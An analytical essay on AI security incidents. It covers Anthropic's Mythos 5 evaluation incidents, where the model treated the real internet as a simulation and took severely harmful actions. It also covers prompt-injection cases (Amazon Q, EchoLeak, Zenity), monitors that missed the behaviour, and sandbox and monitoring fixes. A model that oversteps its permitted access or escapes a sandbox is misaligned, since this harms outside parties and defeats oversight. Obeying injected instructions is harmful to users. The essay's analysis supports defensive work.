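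The search was quick partly because Anthropic gave much of it to AI agents, but it was incomplete. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, published a letter complaining that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is a fair criticism of the monitoring, because Anthropic started looking only after another company's disaster. Anthropic had taken part in METR's assessment in the spring, yet it was still generally reviewing only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact.

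Anthropic has since changed its explanation. In July it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer wants). After further tests, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Mythos 5 repeatedly decided that the real internet was a simulation. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Better-behaved models would therefore have helped, but 30% is still far too high for an evaluator to rely on good behaviour.

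Anthropic also says that it did not anticipate the incidents in its pre-release testing, which had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. Gaps in threat modelling contributed here too, but the closest thing to a limiting factor was that nobody had verified that the network was isolated. A routine check could have fixed that without any deeper understanding of the model.

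### Prompt injection in deployed products

There is no well-documented public example of theft from a deployed product like the email assistant, so the third kind of case has to be tested with a near miss and two demonstrations.

In one near miss, Amazon released its coding assistant, Amazon Q, with an intruder's instructions in it. OWASP had already included both parts of this threat, prompt injection and supply-chain vulnerabilities, in its 2025 list. The incident was mostly a failure of basic security. Any software company needs to control who can change its code and check each version before release, and Amazon's controls failed. A filter for malicious emails would not have helped, because the instructions came with the product.

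EchoLeak and Zenity's demonstration are closer to the email firm's problem. Microsoft repaired the flaw behind EchoLeak, but it only blocked particular prompts after Zenity's demonstration. The agent that Zenity copied could both retrieve private data and send it. It's unclear from the accounts whether the original's designers had overlooked this risk or accepted it, and a better threat model would have helped only if they had overlooked it.

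None of the three supports the view that immature threat modelling is the binding constraint for the industry, where prompt injection has topped the lists for years. That view can be nearly true for a single firm, which may not know about a threat that every specialist can name. At least one developer in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' study had not known about prompt injection, although their system was already reading strangers' emails. Such a company would gain little from a better-run control for a threat it had never considered, but an afternoon with a decent threat catalogue could lead it to restrict the assistant's access.

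### What the developers changed

The developers' repairs are a rough guide to what they think went wrong. The table sorts some of these repairs by the formula's three terms.

| What the change improves | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the threat | Searches for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and attacks by its own AI red teams | Asks partners to have the model try to escape, under supervision, before the test begins |
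| Having an effective control | Virtual machines and two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work | Stronger sandboxes, and a classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen |
| Making the control work on the day | Alerts day and night, with an expectation that staff pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem | Confirmation before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed |

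Most of the effort goes into the second and third rows. Both companies describe their own work, and OpenAI was still developing some of its changes when it published its report.

Two of Anthropic's smaller changes come from a better understanding of the attacker. Partners should confirm that each task is solvable, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look elsewhere for a solution. They should also write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access, because the model may then conclude that whatever it reaches is fake.

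OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. When Anthropic tried its after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, they missed it because the model's reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. Anthropic's new monitors, which block actions in real time, caught such behaviour reliably.

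An alert also has to lead to a decision. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the alert was real and the responders had traced it to the right evaluation, so this rule would have stopped the run two weeks before the attack.
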